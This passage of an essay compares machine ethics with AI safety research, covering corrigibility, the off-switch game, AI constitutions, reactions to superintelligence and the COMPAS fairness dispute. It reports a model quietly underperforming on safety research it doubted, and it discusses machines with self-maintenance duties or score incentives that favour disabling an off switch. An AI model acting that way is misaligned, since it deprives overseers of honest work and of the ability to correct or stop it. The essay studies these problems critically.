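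The dilemma has 18 possible cases, because the harm at stake has three levels, the benefit has three, and the decision is either fully autonomous or not. The antibiotic row settles the nine cases with a fully autonomous decision in favour of accepting it. Of the other nine, the symptom relief row settles two in favour of accepting, the chemotherapy row settles six in favour of trying again, and the facial surgery row settles the last one the same way. Four training cases were therefore enough to settle all 18, and the researchers think the rule gets the other 14 right.

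The result is real but modest. Anyone can read the rule and dispute it, which no one can do with a large neural network. But the doctor, or an interface that questions the doctor, must still establish whether the decision is fully autonomous, which alone settles half the cases. The answers treated as correct came partly from the project's own ethicist. Some doctors would reject one of them, because it leaves the patient in the symptom relief case believing a false rumour that the doctor could quickly correct.

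The rule also fails outside its original dilemma. The researchers planned to try it on other dilemmas with the same three duties. Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments for an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody knows. Autonomy scores 0 for both. The first treatment scores +2 on nonmaleficence and −2 on beneficence, and the second scores the reverse. The first is ahead by 4 on nonmaleficence, so it wins under the chemotherapy row. The second is ahead by 4 on beneficence, so it wins under the facial surgery row. The rule therefore ranks each treatment above the other.

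This contradiction cannot arise among the original 18 cases, where the treatment that prevents harm is also the one that does good. The researchers expected such problems and proposed adding the new case so that the program could learn a better rule. This is a sensible approach for a program that gives advice, but a machine that acts by itself might do harm before anyone notices the fault. The approach also works only if the machine lets people change its rule.

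### A machine that knows what is right may not do it

A machine could judge every ethical case correctly and still use those judgments for some purpose other than acting ethically, just as a swindler may understand honesty very well. AI safety researchers therefore ask what goal a machine is pursuing as well as whether its ethical judgments are correct.

Machine ethicists mostly proposed testing a machine's answers and behaviour. Allen and colleagues describe a *Moral Turing Test*, in which a judge reads descriptions of a person's actions and a machine's without knowing which is which. The machine fails if the judge can identify it more often than chance. They worry that this standard is too low, since people often behave badly. Moor would rather ask a robot to justify its decisions and see whether the justifications are as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers.

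A machine with a bad goal could pass both tests if it was capable enough to behave well while people were checking. MedEthEx could not do this because it has no goals and cannot detect when someone is testing it. The concern applies to machines that can plan and predict what their testers will do.

The roboticists Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield showed how easily ethical knowledge can be used for another purpose. Their robots predict the result of each possible action and choose by scoring the results. A practical reason for this design, according to Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, is that engineers find it much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or virtues.

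In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Vanderelst and Winfield describe three experiments with small humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a person. This stand-in played a guessing game, and the ethical robot, which knew the right choice, helped when it predicted a mistake. The researchers then changed how the robot scored the results to create a competitive version, which tried to win for itself, and an aggressive version, which tried to make the player lose. All three versions needed the same ability to predict the player's actions and their results. The researchers concluded that building an ethical robot makes an unethical one easier to build, and that preventing misuse requires laws as well as engineering.

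The experiments show that a machine's ethical understanding and its aims are separate parts of its design, so getting one right does not guarantee getting the other right. They also raise a problem for people who want machines to accept correction, because anyone able to correct a robot can also make it behave unethically. However, we can learn little from a guessing game about how a superintelligence would behave, and people changed these robots on purpose.

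### Obedience and correction

Several machine ethicists objected to building machines that simply obey. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson lists "slave-like obedience" among the faults of Asimov's laws, the second of which requires robots to follow human orders unless this would harm someone. He prefers a robot that weighs its duties in each situation, including a duty to maintain itself. The robot should put its user's needs first when she is in great danger, but might put its own first when nothing else is pressing.

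Anderson explains that the robot has a duty of self-maintenance so that it can carry out its other duties to its user, and that this duty does not give it any moral standing. The duty is sensible for a household robot that has to recharge its battery, but it would also give a more capable machine a reason to stop people from switching it off. Anderson's safeguard is that other duties can outweigh self-maintenance, which works only if the machine weighs them correctly.

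The same interviewers asked whether people would wrong an autonomous machine by loading their own values into it. Susan Leigh Anderson replied that people need not worry about a machine's autonomy until it shows the qualities of a full ethical agent. Moor takes a similar view in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. He holds that robots that are not full ethical agents would have no rights, so people could repair or reprogram one that malfunctioned. Both philosophers ask whether people would be entitled to correct a machine and assume they would be able to.

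Wallach, a leading machine ethicist, came closer to the safety researchers' problem. He wrote in 2009 that future intelligent robots "might want to override restraints". He concluded that engineers should make morality part of a system's foundations rather than add it later, so that the machine would have no wish to escape its restraints. He also asked whether society could ensure that advanced AI would be "friendly to humans". Yudkowsky had been writing about "Friendly AI" for years, so Wallach may not have reached the worry independently.

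Some people in machine ethics did not want machines to make moral decisions. Anderson and Anderson name three contributors to their 2011 collection, McLaren, Seville and Field, who were uncomfortable with the idea. A machine that only advises people avoids much of the problem, as long as people remain willing and able to ignore its advice.

### Corrigibility

Researchers in Yudkowsky's circle named the problem of correction and gave it a technical form. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system *corrigible* if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". The phrase "what its creators regard as" means that the system must cooperate even when it thinks its creators are making a mistake.

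A corrigible system would let its programmers change it or shut it down, and preferably help them do so. It would not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure such as an off switch broke, the system would repair it or tell someone. If the system built other machines or altered itself, it would preserve the programmers' ability to make corrections.

These demands are hard to meet in a machine that chooses whichever action has the highest expected score. Suppose that the machine gets 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone presses the off switch. Disabling the switch then raises its expected score. If the programmers award 15 points for a shutdown, the machine can score more by getting itself shut down, perhaps by frightening someone into pressing the switch. The programmers could try to make the two outcomes worth exactly the same, so that the machine gains nothing by preventing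 or provoking a shutdown. But it then also gains nothing by repairing a broken switch or by putting one in the next machine it builds. Soares and colleagues examined a more careful version of this approach and concluded that the problem was still open.

The four machine ethicists did not state the problem in this form. Moor and the Andersons assumed that people could correct a machine, and Wallach hoped that a moral machine would not resist. This supports part of the founder claim, since Yudkowsky was among the people who turned a general worry into a problem that other researchers could work on. It doesn't show that nobody else would have done so later. The machine ethicists also had less reason to try, because the Andersons deliberately kept to immediate, practical cases and Moor thought that even explicit ethical robots were some way off.

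### Constitutions and codes for language models

AI companies now write documents that set out how their models should behave. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath, Kundu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method of using such a document in training at Anthropic. A model answers a question, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The researchers train the model on the rewritten answers. They then have a model judge which of two answers better follows the principles, and reward the trained model for producing the kind of answer it prefers. In Wallach's terms this is a hybrid, because it combines top-down principles with bottom-up learning.

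These documents need a rule for which comes first when good judgement and human control conflict. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to give a very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and generally to rank this above their wider ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and a model might have mistaken values without knowing it. A model may still object openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not use lies or sabotage to get its way.

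Microsoft has drafted a stricter-sounding code that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code is nearly the opposite of Michael Anderson's proposal, in which no duty always comes first.

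A document does not show how a model will behave after training. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research than on comparable tasks and had not disclosed this. The worse work was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the research. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right.

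The company did not find the exact cause, so it is not known whether the doubts produced the poor work. If they did, the case illustrates well how the two communities' questions differ. The model had identified ethical considerations, as an explicit ethical agent should, and some of its objections may have been good. But it left the researchers with worse results than they realized, on work meant to make AI safer. Quietly doing an assignment badly denies colleagues the chance to argue, change the plan or find somebody else, which an open refusal would give them.

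### Does good judgement include accepting correction?

Machine ethicists have a good reply, which is that a wise agent accepts checks on its power because it knows that it might be wrong and that other people can't see into its mind. A new surgeon who is confident about an operation still lets a senior colleague stop it, and we would think worse of her judgement if she didn't. On this view, a machine that resists all correction has failed as a moral agent too, so corrigibility is part of machine ethics.

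Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues (2017) made a similar idea precise in *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person it serves and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. But if the person knows whether the plan is good, the machine can propose it and let her decide. She will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The machine therefore does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off.

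This result depends on the machine being uncertain whether the plan is good. If it becomes certain that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 10. If the person would wrongly stop a good plan one time in ten, asking her is worth only 9, so the machine has a reason to go ahead without her. The machine might be certain because it is right or because its training went wrong, and people may be unable to tell which. Safety researchers want it to accept correction in both cases, so they are reluctant to let corrigibility depend on the machine's judgement.

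A machine that accepts every order is only as good as the people who control it. Vanderelst and Winfield's robots became aggressive because somebody changed them, and this risk is the strongest support for the machine ethicists' complaint about slave-like obedience. A machine that may openly refuse orders, but may not deceive people or resist shutdown, avoids some of the dangers of both obedience and disobedience. It could decline to help a criminal and still allow its makers to correct its mistakes. But it would also let a criminal who had taken it over switch it off or retrain it, so people would still have to control who has access.

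In 2006, Allen and colleagues asked whether a robot should hand a decision to its human controllers if every option it can see might harm someone, and whether a robot that did so would be autonomous enough. Safety researchers also want the robot to defer in a harder case, when its controllers tell it to stop but it sees an option it thinks is harmless and good.

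## How machine ethicists treated superintelligence

Machine ethicists heard about superintelligence early, but few of them worked on it. Some doubted that anyone would build a superintelligent machine, some feared that the subject would hurt their credibility, and some were more interested in machines they expected sooner. The record of how they treated it begins with their symposium in the autumn of 2005, when the Singularity Institute was still small and had little standing among academics.

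### Nineteen papers

AAAI's list of the symposium papers gives a fair idea of what the contributors cared about. The table groups the papers based on their titles, so the categories are rough.

| Subject | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a machine behave ethically | 9 | A mobile robot based on utilitarianism; robots that reason about their duties in formal logic |
| The standing of machines and their place in human life | 5 | The legal status of a "nonbiological machine"; the paradox of social robotics |
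| What machine ethics is and whether it makes sense | 4 | The nature and importance of the field; a critical comparison with human ethics |
| Whether intelligent machines threaten humanity's future | 1 | Selmer Bringsjord's reply to a famous warning by Bill Joy |

The practical papers mostly differ over which ethical theory a machine should follow and how to program it. Allen and colleagues single out a logic of obligation and permission, a neural network that evaluates ethical decisions, and a tool for analysing rules through cases. None of the nine titles suggests a machine more capable than its makers.

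### The paper that the organisers turned down

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had offered machine ethicists a paper on superintelligence, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005). He argued that machines much more intelligent than people would upset the rough equality on which modern societies rest, and called for a public movement to regulate the goals of such machines. One threat he listed was that machines would rule the world, "for themselves or more likely for a human elite".

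The organisers rejected Hibbard's paper but invited him to present a poster and a short abstract. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he says they also rejected a paper by a well-known writer on AI ethics, whom he does not name. He says both papers dealt with the practical problems that intelligent machines would cause, such as nearly total unemployment. The second paper may therefore have had little to do with machines taking control.

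One review survives because Hibbard published it with his replies. The reviewer thought Hibbard had squeezed too much into a short paper and made too many "false or questionable statements". Most of the examples concern ordinary politics and ethics. Hibbard had written that human societies were moving towards equality, that people are roughly equal in intelligence, and that a political process must ultimately settle what machines value. The reviewer doubted all three claims and objected that few ethicists would settle a moral dispute by a vote.

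At least one of the reviewer's objections looks hasty. The reviewer asked why intelligent machines would value everyone's happiness, and Hibbard answered that he was recommending this, not predicting it. The paper supports his answer, since he had written that the machines' values "should be for the long-term well-being of all humans". But he then wrote that they "will" value everyone's happiness, so the misreading is understandable.

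The most important objection is to Hibbard's premise that intelligence is "the ultimate source of power in the world", which the reviewer called "surely false". Hibbard replied that humans rule over other species because they are cleverer. Both have a point. Intelligence does not explain much about who has power among humans, since generals and billionaires are not usually the cleverest people in their countries. But chimpanzees have no say in what happens to their forests, and they differ from us largely in intelligence. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would be to us as we are to chimpanzees therefore has good reason to fear it, while someone who thinks it would be like a clever person facing a general has little.

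The reviewer disputed Hibbard's claims but never said that superintelligence was an unsuitable subject. The invitation to present a poster also suggests that the organisers were not trying to keep the subject out. Hibbard has a stake in the dispute, and he does not say why they refused the other paper. The episode is therefore weak evidence of hostility to the subject, but it does show that somebody raised it with machine ethicists at their first large meeting and that they did not take it up.

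Hibbard also complained that nearly all the papers about programming ethics relied on logic, with one exception that used a neural network, and that none relied on learning from rewards. He thought that a truly intelligent machine would learn this way, and that what it learned from experience would be liable to override ethical rules written in logic. His complaint remains relevant because companies now use rewards to train their most capable models, and much of AI safety is about what the models learn as a result.

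### Bringsjord's answer to Bill Joy

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, was the only contributor who wrote about humanity's future, and he argued that the danger was exaggerated. In his keynote talk at the symposium, he replied to Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who had warned in *Wired* in April 2000 that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robots might leave no place for people. Joy wanted society to give up the most dangerous of these technologies. Bringsjord argued that Joy's case failed for AI and robotics, and that people should be more afraid of what other people might do with robots.

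In the published version, Bringsjord added an argument that the human mind is not a computation. If it were, he reasoned, the world's best scientists and engineers should have built a machine with human cognitive powers after enough years of trying, and he thought 50 years was enough. They had been trying since about 1950, and no machine could yet hold a conversation as well as a sharp toddler.

The argument's weak point is the figure of 50 years, because Bringsjord had no way to show that it was the right one. He had asked people who disagreed with him how many years of failure would change their minds, and said that none of them ever gave him a number. His example of failure also no longer holds, because today's language models converse far better than any toddler. The argument shows how seriously he doubted that anyone would build the machines Joy feared, though his reply to Joy did not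 depend on it.

Other speakers were more open-minded. Bringsjord said that Moor and the philosopher Steve Torrance had done first-rate thinking at the same meeting while assuming that human-level robots would eventually arrive. The organisers also saw machine ethics as an answer to Joy. They suggested that all fear of intelligent machines might come from the idea of autonomous machines without ethics, and later argued that building ethics into machines was more realistic than giving up the technology.

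Joy's article appeared three months before Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute, so machine ethicists could have read it in a world without Yudkowsky. They noticed the hazard but treated it as one more reason to continue their existing work. They did not ask whether ethical principles would still constrain a machine that could outwit the people who wrote them.

### A deliberately modest field

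In the 2021 interview by Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson explained why he and Susan Leigh Anderson did not work on superintelligence. When they began, he recalled, most people thought machine ethics itself was science fiction. So they "purposefully limited the scope" of their research to immediate, practical concerns, hoping to convince people that the work was necessary. They wanted to show that even partly autonomous systems do things that matter ethically, that a computer can represent ethics, and that ethical principles can guide what a machine does. Unlike a paper about superintelligence, a working program that advised doctors was a good way to show these things.

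Michael Anderson said it remained to be seen whether superintelligence would become real, but that if people gave little thought to how such machines should treat them, they would probably have little say in the matter. This warning resembles Yudkowsky's, but Anderson gave it seven years after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made the subject widely known, and in reply to interviewers who had raised it, so we can infer little from it about what he would have concluded on his own.

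Susan Leigh Anderson gave a different reason in the same interview. She expected that, for the foreseeable future, engineers would build autonomous systems for particular domains, each with a limited number of ethically relevant features. This was a reasonable forecast for most of the field's history, but it failed within two years, by which time millions of people were using language models that would discuss almost anything.

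A document from the time supports Michael Anderson's memory of his motives, which may have become neater over 16 years. In 2006, Allen and colleagues asked whether they were crossing the line into science fiction, "or perhaps worse", into the kind of fantasy that people often associate with AI. They answered that they were not futurists and did not know whether the apparent barriers to AI were real. They joked that the disasters in the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films would not happen by their "sell-by dates" of 2029 and 2199. They also thought engineers should reassure the public that they had anticipated such problems, which suggests Allen and colleagues were worried about public perception as well as whether the fear was justified.

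Machine ethicists needed public money too. The Andersons' report on the symposium, *The status of machine ethics*, acknowledges a grant from the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research. Neither of them says the grant influenced their choice of subject, but applicants for such grants have an obvious reason to avoid being associated with killer robots.

### Colin Allen's doubts

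Colin Allen reported in *The Future of Moral Machines*, a *New York Times* article from the end of 2011, that many of his colleagues thought the very idea of a moral machine was "a kind of joke". He also distanced himself from people who predicted a *technological singularity*, a point at which machines suddenly pass human intelligence. He thought they assumed too much, above all that intelligence is fundamentally a matter of computation. Newer research on brains, bodies and their surroundings had cast doubt on that assumption.

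Allen also said that the optimists among these people expected superhuman machines to be essentially friendly. Yudkowsky believed nearly the opposite. Allen added that "friendly A.I." would need considerable scientific progress, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view than Allen's tone suggests.

Allen wanted something much more modest. A breath-testing lock keeps anyone who has drunk too much from starting a car, but it would also stop a driver who had a couple of drinks with dinner and now has a four-year-old in the back seat who needs a doctor. Allen thought engineers could already build a car that estimated the risk of an accident, let the driver override the lock, and recorded that the driver had taken responsibility. Designers could make such improvements within five or ten years, whether or not a superintelligence ever arrived.

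In an online discussion of the essay, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy told Allen that nobody had any idea how to build a machine that followed moral principles, and that people should not be trying. Allen replied that if nobody had a clue how to give machines subtle moral judgement, trying would express only a "science fiction hope", which he had "been at pains to avoid". He was defending his modest project against people who thought even that was a fantasy, so he had little to gain by taking up a more ambitious one.

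### The case against machine ethics as practised

In 2009, people connected with the Singularity Institute began to address machine ethicists directly. In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, presented at a conference on computing and philosophy in Tokyo that October, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) pointed out that the field usually assumed machines would be less capable than people, that designers would improve them step by step, and that they would live in a human society. The three agreed that this described the near future well. If a household robot weighs its duties badly, its owner complains and the maker corrects the next model. But they thought the assumptions might fail for machines at least as capable as people, and that the problem deserved research in advance because such machines could have very large effects.

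In a companion paper, *Which consequentialism?* (2009), Shulman and the same two colleagues examined the suggestion that a moral machine should judge actions by their consequences. They contrasted such a machine, which might have only an ethical theory, with human utilitarians, whose sympathies and habits usually stop them from following their theory to a horrible conclusion. They concluded that machine ethicists needed to draw on moral psychology.

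Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, made the fullest case. They asked readers to imagine a genie that will return in fifty years, demand a set of moral principles, and then enforce them throughout the universe for ever. It has enormous power, and it follows its instructions exactly, without common sense. Muehlhauser and Helm tried several instructions on it:

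- **Maximise pleasure.** The genie might fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat one blissful experience.
- **Minimise human suffering.** It might painlessly kill everyone.
- **Satisfy people's desires.** It might rewire people so that they wanted only to lie quietly on the ground.
- **Obey a list of rules.** If the rules are separate from its goals, it has a reason to get round them. If they are part of its goals, somebody has to define words such as "harm" and "human" precisely.

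They had another objection to machines that learn ethics from examples, as several machine ethicists had proposed. A machine may learn a pattern that fits the training cases but is not the one its teachers intended. They illustrate this with an old story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

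The objection is sound even though the story may not be true. MedEthEx's rule contradicts itself on a new dilemma, much the way Muehlhauser and Helm expected such rules to fail. But they listed the Andersons' approach among the many theories they had no space to consider.

The idea that a superintelligent machine would follow instructions literally, like a genie, is now the least convincing part of the argument, because language models are usually good at working out what people mean by a vague instruction. The worry remains, but it is now more about the machine's goals than about how precisely someone worded its instructions.

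Muehlhauser and Helm thought they were extending machine ethics. They quoted Moor's remark that "More powerful machines need more powerful machine ethics", and recommended that a superintelligent machine aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder about their values. They admitted that nobody knew how to calculate this, or whose values to start from.

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox wrote that the growth of research on machine ethics had "not brought real progress", because most papers only argued about which school of human ethics to put into a machine. They objected that a machine could pass the Moral Turing Test without any motivation to act morally. They wanted a machine that was stable and safe, preferably with a mathematical proof, rather than one that deliberated about right and wrong and reached uncertain conclusions.

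Yampolskiy and Fox proposed a new field of safety engineering, and one of its methods was to confine a capable machine and ask it only safe questions. For example, a scientist might have two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test. The machine would be allowed to say only which to test first. Bad advice would delay the cure by three years, but the machine could not introduce a dangerous design, because the scientist invented both cures. Yampolskiy and Fox admitted that a superintelligence might defeat any such arrangement and called it a stopgap.

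Their complaint about the literature is partly unfair, since several machine ethicists had built programs that worked on small problems. But none of those programs could have shown whether a machine would keep its principles once it could change them. Yampolskiy and Fox borrowed an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to explain why it might. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed and would foresee that taking it would lead him to kill. A machine would have the same reason to protect its goals, whether they were good or bad.

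Bostrom and Yudkowsky treated machine ethics and superintelligence as one subject. The abstract of *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* covers near-term issues, the safety of AI with nearly human intelligence, the moral status of machines, and superintelligence. Others on their side, like machine ethicists, kept the two subjects more separate. An *AI risk bibliography draft* on LessWrong left out most of the machine ethics literature. It included machine ethics articles only if they discussed the subject in the explicit context of existential risk.

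### The replies

Moor helped to bring the groups together in print. In 2012 he, Eden and two other editors published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of long chapters on superintelligence, many with a short reply by someone else. In the introduction, three of the four editors and a co-author wrote that the consequences of greater-than-human intelligence would be profound and "conceivably dire for humanity as we know it".

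Allen and Wallach replied to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist. Omohundro had argued that almost any goal gives a rational machine reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, so that a robot built only to play chess would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess. They made several objections:

- Nobody knows the computing power of a human brain. Scientists cannot calculate it even for a tiny worm with 302 neurons.
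- Computing power alone does not produce intelligence. IBM's Watson, which had beaten champions at a television quiz, could do many things that no squirrel can do but lacked a squirrel's adaptive intelligence. "So can a tractor", they added.
- Biologists and economists no longer think that selfish maximisers are the best model of living things. Even bacteria cooperate.
- Omohundro assumed that because a machine could do something, it would.

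The final objection fails because Omohundro had explained why the machine would act this way: more resources would help it win more games of chess. The points about computing power concern when such machines might arrive, and engineers have since built broadly capable ones without first working out how much computing a brain does. The point about selfish maximisers is the strongest. Omohundro derived his machine's behaviour from a mathematical ideal, and real machines, especially those that learn from human writing, may not closely resemble that ideal. Allen and Wallach did accept that people need to design machines carefully to live with them.

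In a separate reply to Yudkowsky, Allen mainly complained that Yudkowsky gave engineers nothing to work with. Yudkowsky had warned against choosing the wrong goal and against assuming that a system would work outside the conditions it was tested in. Allen thought this was correct but about as useful as telling an investor to buy low and sell high. He called the story about the tanks apocryphal and said he had first heard it more than 25 years earlier. He also noted that Yudkowsky cited nothing more recent than 2004, although people had since published detailed designs for well-behaved autonomous systems.

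Allen had a serious argument behind his irritation. Yudkowsky asked readers to "flash forward" to a superhuman machine, and Allen wanted to know how such a machine would come about. A machine that reasons from explicit rules would probably fail differently from one that learns its behaviour, and a machine descended from self-driving cars might pose different dangers from one descended from military robots. Allen did not deny that there were existential risks, but he thought people could not assess them without knowing how engineers would build the machine. Later progress has partly supported him, since much of today's safety research deals with faults specific to large neural networks, which few people in 2012 expected to matter so much.

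Miles Brundage criticised the whole idea of relying on a machine's ethics in *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014). He argued that machine ethics might make good behaviour more likely but could never guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. He added that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good outcomes for society. A government with thousands of perfectly ethical robots could still lose a war to a government with ruthless ones. Muehlhauser and Helm's proposal has the same problem, because it does nothing about people who decline to use it.

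### Disbelief, reputation or a different question?

A machine ethicist who said nothing about superintelligence in 2005 might have had different reasons for her silence. If she thought human-level AI was a century away, we would expect her to have become more interested as AI improved. If she was protecting her reputation, we would expect her to have spoken up once respectable people did. If she was asking a different question, neither AI progress nor respectable people's interest would necessarily have affected her much.

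There is good evidence that Bringsjord and Allen did not believe in superintelligence, since both publicly gave their reasons. Allen had, however, joined in the agnostic statement of 2006. Disbelief fits other machine ethicists less well, since Moor and Torrance were willing to assume human-level robots.

Concern for reputation best explains the Andersons' choice, because Michael Anderson said so, and the worry about science fiction in 2006 suggests that others shared this concern. But it cannot explain everything. When the 2012 book gave machine ethicists a respectable place to discuss superintelligence, Allen and Wallach used it to explain their doubts, so they had not been hiding agreement with Yudkowsky.

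It is harder to show that people were asking a different question, since someone might choose a modest question out of disbelief or embarrassment. The symposium list is probably the best evidence. A philosopher who wonders whether a machine can have legal rights, or a programmer who wants a robot to reason about its duties, already has an interesting problem and needs no further reason for not working on another one.

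The explanations have different consequences for the founder claim. If machine ethicists did not believe in superintelligence, their disbelief would probably have faded as machines improved, with or without Yudkowsky. If superintelligence embarrassed them, the embarrassment would have lasted until somebody made the subject respectable, and that person could have been Yudkowsky, Bostrom or a well-known computer scientist. If they were working on a different question, they might never have founded a field of AI risk, and somebody else would have had to do it.

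### How early the contact began

Machine ethics developed alongside work on superintelligence almost from the start. Hibbard cites a 2003 paper by Bostrom on ethical issues in advanced AI, from a volume whose first-named editor is I. Smit. This is almost certainly Iva Smit, who wrote a paper with Wallach and Allen for the 2005 symposium. At least one contributor had therefore probably come across Bostrom's views on superintelligence about two years before the meeting, when the field had barely begun to organise.

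This weakens the comparison less than it might seem to, because Bostrom had defined superintelligence in 1998, before the Singularity Institute existed, so Smit could have encountered his ideas in a world without Yudkowsky. Later contact weakens it more. By 2012 Torrance was writing that predictions of a singularity made work on machine ethics more urgent, and he cited Yudkowsky on friendly AI. Torrance had been willing to think about human-level robots in 2005, so he might have reached the same view without that contact, but there is now no way to check.

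Contact with forecasters of superintelligence may also have put people off the subject. Allen was impatient mostly with those who predicted a date by extrapolating the growth of computing power. If he had never met them, he might have found the dangers of superhuman machines easier to discuss, or he might never have thought about those dangers.

The reaction to Joy is the clearest evidence, because his warning was independent of the Singularity Institute. He was a respected engineer writing in a popular magazine, yet five years later only one of the 19 symposium papers was about his frightening article, and that paper rejected his warning. Hearing the warning was not enough to make machine ethicists organise around it. But they heard it when no machine could talk as well as a toddler, and a community that first heard it in 2023 might have behaved quite differently.

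## How the fairness and accountability community defined harm

Fairness researchers typically defined harm as a loss that a system already in use imposed on particular people, and on some groups more than others. They started with the people affected by a decision, such as an applicant whose loan a program turned down or a defendant it marked as dangerous, whereas machine ethicists started by asking how a machine should make the decision.

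### Two early sources

The fairness and accountability community took part of its vocabulary from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the values that people build into technology. In 1996 they called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and they described three kinds of bias. *Preexisting bias* comes from society, as when a lender's program repeats its managers' prejudices. *Technical bias* comes from the limits of the machine, as when a screen can show only a few flights at a time and travel agents mostly book the ones at the top. *Emergent bias* appears only in use, as when a system that relies on written instructions reaches people who read poorly. Nobody can find emergent bias just by reading the code, which was an early reason to study systems in use.

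Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave a mathematical definition of fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They began with a newspaper report that a credit card company chose which cards to show visitors to its website based on a tracking network's guesses about them. The company might steer members of minorities towards worse offers, even unintentionally.

Their principle is that a program should treat similar people similarly. Someone first assigns each pair of people a distance from 0 to 1, based on how much they differ in ways that matter for the task. The program may choose partly by chance, but two people's chances of any outcome may differ by no more than the distance between them. If two customers are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 per cent chance of seeing the better card, the other's chance must be between 60 and 80 per cent.

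Dwork and colleagues thought it was not enough to require *statistical parity*, under which each group receives good offers in proportion to its numbers. A lender could meet that requirement even if the only minority customers it made offers to were those least likely to repay.

"Fairness Through Awareness" acknowledged that the distances, which determine who counts as similar to whom, are hard to set. It argued that they should be public, and anticipated that a regulator would impose them or a civil rights organisation would propose them. The company could pursue its profits as it liked, but it could not set the distances itself. The mathematical framework thus reflected distrust of the company three years before Hardt helped to organise the Montreal workshop.

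### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which accused a program called COMPAS of bias against black defendants. Northpointe sold the program to American courts to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Its scores came from 137 questions, which defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records. Northpointe kept the exact calculations secret, and *Machine Bias* objected that this prevented defendants and the public from seeing what might be causing a difference between groups.

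ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters tested the algorithm in Broward County, Florida, where the authorities used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters used the state's open-records law to obtain the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, then matched the scores to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted any score above 4 out of 10 as higher risk and any new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out minor matters such as traffic tickets.

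| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk (positive predictive value) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

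A black defendant who did not reoffend was almost twice as likely as a white one to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that the rating meant much the same for both groups, since about six in ten people who received it in each group went on to reoffend. Both sides' figures were correct. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was assessing the test from the point of view of its customers, who were mainly judges. A judge wants to know how many people with this rating will reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely she is to get the rating anyway.

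ProPublica mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. But the mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

A more serious problem is that the reporters, like Northpointe, could count only arrests. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, they will arrest more black people for the same behaviour. The scores and the records used to check them could then be wrong in the same direction, and the check would not reveal the error.

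### Why no test could satisfy both sides

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the disagreement follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the *base rate*, the share of a group who reoffend. Let PPV be the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then, for any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For example, suppose a test has a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3, and is used on 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5. Of the 500 who will reoffend, the test rates 70 per cent, or 350, as high risk. Those 350 must be 70 per cent of everyone it rates high risk, so it rates 500 people high risk and is wrong about 150. Those 150 are among the 500 people who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 30 per cent.

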